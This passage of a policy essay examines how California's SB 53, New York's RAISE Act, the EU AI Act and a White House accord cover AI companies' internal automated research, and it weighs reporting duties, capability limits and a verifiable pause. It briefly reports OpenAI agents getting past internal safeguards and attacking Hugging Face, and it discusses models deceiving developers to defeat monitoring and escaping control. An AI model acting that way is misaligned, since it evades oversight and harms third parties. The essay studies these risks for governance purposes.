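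A company could also write a complete and truthful summary without mentioning how much of its research AI does. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Faster research is not on the list, so a company whose agents had doubled its research pace would have to report this only if its own assessment linked the pace to one of those harms. The law also lets each developer define its own thresholds and, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Officials comparing two companies' summaries might not be able to tell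 which company had automated more.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

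These conditions could exclude serious events in automated research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past internal safeguards and attacked Hugging Face. If an attack like that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, a developer has to report it only if the agents used deception and catastrophic risk rose materially. The developer makes the first judgement on both points.

Employees may notice things their company does not report. Toner, Beers and their co-authors point out that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so they are little help to someone worried about a dangerous but lawful use of agents. They cite SB 53 as an example of protections designed for AI developers' staff. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from these staff.

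### New York's additions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model, deployment and catastrophic risk, so it has many of the same gaps. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The differences mostly favour the regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They need approval from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own safety framework. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual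 revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI.

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so this duty begins before release. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It would identify the developer to the state but would not describe how the company builds the model.

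MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped a requirement for third-party audits but lets the regulator, a new office, add reporting duties. The office might therefore be able to ask for figures on automated research without a new statute. It would also be easier to change which figures it asks for as research changes.

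### The European trigger

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models that a company places on the market, meaning it makes them available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development. A company could argue that this exemption covers an in-house research agent, but the argument would be weak if the company planned to sell the same model later.

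Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may also fail to cover internal use outside the EU, and the leading American companies can do all their research in the United States. If such a company never offers a model in Europe, it may have no obligations to European regulators when it uses that model to build the next one.

The Act does cover a model's development once the model is on the market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the provider must then assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the code includes loss of control among the risks to assess. According to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the Act requires disclosure directly to regulators, whereas California requires developers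 to publish their transparency reports.

These duties can still take effect late. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and takes six months to build its successor, two-thirds of the work on the successor may be done by the time the older model reaches the European market.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
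| Main trigger | Release to a third party | Release to a third party | Placing on the EU market |
| Model used only inside the company | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | May fall outside the Act |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Standard figure for automation | None | None | None |

None of these laws requires a person to choose, judge or approve the changes that AI makes to its successor. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but not who must review them. The EU's rule on human oversight applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, which do not include AI research. If its published framework was accurate, a company could probably let software adopt every change to its main training code that passed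 a fixed test and still comply with all three laws.

### When a strong model uses too little compute

Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But they work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X in December that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art.

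SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a figure for pretraining alone would not settle whether the law applies. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) reports that McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of this year's Claude models therefore seem to fall below the threshold in both states.

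Anthropic is probably a frontier developer. A company becomes one once it has begun to train a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a reply to the post argues that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having passed that threshold. But the transparency reports and internal-use summaries cover only a developer's frontier models. Anthropic could have the November model build a successor without having to give California a summary if the model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but not if it used 1.1 × 10²⁶. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the model exceeds the threshold.

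The gap will widen as training methods improve. Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
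| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Developers usually use such savings to train stronger models, so their largest models may stay above the legal threshold. But the model that falls below it is as capable as the one the law used to cover.

Automated research makes this problem worse in two ways. First, its main products include compute multipliers, so the more successful it is, the faster the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Second, SB 53 counts only the compute that goes into a particular model. A company could have agents run thousands of experiments totaling 10²⁷ operations, use the results to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵, and stay below the threshold.

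Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend new definitions. It must take into account whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on a company's total research compute might meet both conditions, and it would cover the experiments too. It would also cover companies that do a lot of harmless research, so it would suit a reporting requirement better than a restriction.

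backslashN raises a broader worry about international agreements. Many proposals rely on monitoring the largest groups of chips, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model without them. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. A model that needs a quarter as much could be trained on about 7,000 chips in the same time, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

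### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass people. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", which leaves self-regulation in place.

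The September text had no dates. In December, the companies (with xAI now listed as SpaceX) agreed to a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out that schedule.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
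| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these steps mentions automated research, though an auditor could examine it. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire their own auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets accounting standards, and financial auditors can lose their licences. AI auditors have no comparable standard for deciding, for example, whether an engineer who approves 60 changes a day is providing oversight.

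Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That describes the legal position fairly, but the terms include dates, so by January anyone can check whether six named companies have hired an auditor. A company that hasn't will have broken a public promise to the president.

Other federal arrangements are also tied to public release or kept secret. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before public release. These tests come sooner than most legal duties, but a company may use a model for research without ever planning to release it. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish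 the voluntary framework behind a June 2 executive order, which sets out how the government reviews leading models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it covers internal use.

Federal action could also remove existing duties. The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (2026) proposed overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulator. If Congress adopted the proposal, companies might no longer have to send internal-use summaries to California or New York, and the accord has no equivalent requirement.

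### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, outsiders learn most about automated research through evaluators the companies invite in. Anthropic wants the evaluators it hosts to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its figures on automation. In October it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners inside large banks. According to its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited publishing rights.

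OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR staff at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
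| Who decides to publish | METR | Each organisation |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information, request delays |

Both arrangements are much better than relying on a company's own account, but even a narrow redaction can remove the most useful evidence, as happened with METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. Delay also matters more when research is faster. If the pace doubles, a report published three months late misses as much progress as one published six months late did before.

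The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, because they work for the government and have a legal right to access, while evaluators at AI companies get access only by agreement. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Some closeness is unavoidable, since an evaluator has to understand the company's systems and earn enough trust to see them, but an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to be lenient.

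A law could reduce this dependence without forcing companies to reveal their methods to competitors. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe the reason for any redaction in the documents it makes them publish, and to keep the full versions for five years. These rules don't apply to evaluators' reports. If they did, and a regulator could read the full versions, the public would at least know that someone outside the company had checked whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

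The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, already sees some of companies' internal data. On November 29 the government published a letter from the institute to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which drew on the institute's own tests and on companies' figures. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the letter. OpenAI's researchers now direct nearly six workdays of agent work for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "High" for self-improvement. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform.

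OpenAI's ratio was 3.1 in mid-August, so it has almost doubled in about three months. A quarterly report on such a figure could be badly out of date before the next one came out. Detailed accounts remain scarce outside the companies and a few evaluators. On October 14, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI. TIME presented the report as "a rare look" at that work.

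### What companies could have to report

The Georgetown workshop listed indicators of how far automated research has gone. Toner and colleagues favour using a mixture of them, because each is easy to misread by itself.

| Indicator | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments | How far leaders trust AI's research taste | Many experiments have both kinds of designer |
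| How often people review or correct agents | Whether AI handles larger tasks alone | Fewer corrections may mean less checking |
| Gap between internal and released models | How much ability outsiders can't yet test | The answer could help competitors |
| Hiring of engineers and scientists | Which jobs a company expects AI to take over | AI may replace the work before hiring changes |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed training loss | How fast methods improve | Loss misses later training |

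Toner and colleagues consider the gap between internal and released models one of the easiest indicators to collect. Most legal duties begin at release, so regulators could also see from a growing gap that more of the important activity was happening before those duties apply.

GovAI's proposal would require companies to report similar information, including how much of the research AI does, how fast models improve, how the company divides its research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The last item matters most for autonomous self-modification, because the share of research that AI does doesn't show who makes the major decisions. The proposal's co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Pachocki and Clark.

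Another approach, proposed in IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, is for developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that this use is safe. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have had to write a separate report for each of its three internal models, instead of one summary covering several. The developer would still have to decide what counts as "substantially more capable". With a new model almost every month, the reports could also become routine documents that nobody reads closely.

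Some proposals go beyond reporting. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop on autonomous AI research, sets out two thresholds and four recommendations. It recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, even when AI does that work. It also recommends that they detect agents that misuse compute, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft by people or AI systems.

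The recommendation on understanding comes closest to a legal duty to keep people in control, because it would stop engineers from approving changes they don't understand. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector can check whether an engineer signed off a change but can't easily check whether the engineer understood it. An inspector could test this by asking the engineer to explain a random sample of approved changes without help from an AI. The test would take hours, and a company whose engineers failed it would have trouble claiming that its staff were in control.

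The main objection to mandatory reporting, raised by people who have worked in government, is that officials might receive less information than they do now. Some of them told the Georgetown workshop that AI companies already share useful information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what to share. The law might also fix a list of indicators that soon becomes useless. For example, a 2024 rule that required companies to report lines of code would now produce large numbers with little meaning.

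These are good reasons to let a regulator revise the list, but weaker reasons to have no duty at all. Informal sharing depends on goodwill, and a company is most likely to stop sharing when it has something worrying to hide. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive details to the government and a general account to the public. They add that the US government could require private disclosure under existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act.

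### Limits on capability

Reports would show how fast automated research is moving but would not slow it. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Under the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested measuring this by perplexity. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

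Perplexity has some advantages over compute as a basis for limits. A more efficient method lowers the compute a model needs, but perplexity still reflects any improvement in the model's predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from greater efficiency.

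Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he offers to work on shared measures. But he argues that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop pretraining and use all its remaining compute for reinforcement learning, and its model would keep getting better at research while its official pretraining loss stayed the same.

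Companies would also have to agree on a test text and a unit of measurement. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second model predicts the passage better, because its total loss is 240 compared with 250 for the first, but it has the higher perplexity, 3.3 compared with 2.7. Measuring loss per byte of text solves this problem. It doesn't stop a company from training on material that resembles the test, so an outside body would have to keep the text secret and run the measurement.

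Kaplan's criticisms apply more to using perplexity as the only measure than to limits in general. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model and of its ability to do research. A company would then have to game several measures at once, but each added measure would also give companies more room to argue about whether they had reached the limit.

### A pause that others can verify

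Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, but no company can easily see whether its rivals have slowed. Anthropic expects its published figures, including how it divides its compute, to change if companies coordinate, so those figures could be part of the evidence that it has slowed.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies might slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, in a way auditors could check. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the user, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into work that advances capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals for auditors to check. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during a slowdown, when 51% goes to serving customers. Because companies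 could still earn money from their chips, this kind of slowdown would cost them much less than switching the chips off.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. Categorizing the work may be a bigger difficulty, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably is safety work but also produces a better research agent. A narrow rule could also shift effort elsewhere, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra and its researchers turned to other models.

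Better AI would also make a limit on compute less effective. Under the square-root formula for labour and compute, cutting research compute from 66% to 20% lowers the pace of discovery to √(20/66), or about 55%, of its previous level. A 3.3-fold labour uplift would restore the old pace. If agents kept improving during the slowdown, companies would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the agents' research as well.

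Governments would probably have to take part. The Institute for Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated research through international coordination. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the British prime minister made a similar call for urgent international agreement. GovAI suggests limiting how fast capabilities advance, keeping the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and developing verification tools before an agreement is needed.

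Antitrust law is another obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves. American law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like one, even if the motive was safety. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, carries less of this risk. But a company that slows down only if its rivals do too is close to making an agreement. Congress could write a narrow exemption or have a regulator set the limits. An exemption would need supervision, because large companies could use a pause to protect their prices or keep out new competitors.

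### Whether it is too early

Some people think special regulation of automated research would be premature. Salvaggio calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and links talk of an intelligence explosion to the AI boom, noting that Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR's estimate came out. Evidence on whether gains from automated research compound is thin. If progress levels off, a strict limit would delay useful products without preventing any harm from an intelligence explosion. Because of this uncertainty, Toner and colleagues did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

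The same uncertainty is a reason to prepare early. Toner and colleagues also note that clear evidence about the hardest research tasks might appear only shortly before AI could do all of them. In Import AI (2026), Clark compares the present situation to a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments. Clark works for one of the companies accelerating AI development, but the policies he discusses, such as IFP's proposal to develop verification technology, would be useful even to someone who expects a plateau. Verification tools and reporting rules are a small burden compared with a pause, and adopting them doesn't commit anyone to pausing.

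Legislation is also slow compared with the research. California's SB 53 took almost nine months to become law, from its introduction on January 7, 2025, to September 29. New York's act will take effect nine months after the governor signed its final version. If AI companies now improve their models at twice the old rate, each of those periods would bring as much progress as a year and a half did before. A government that waits for proof that gains compound before it starts drafting its first rule would probably still be drafting it several generations of models later.
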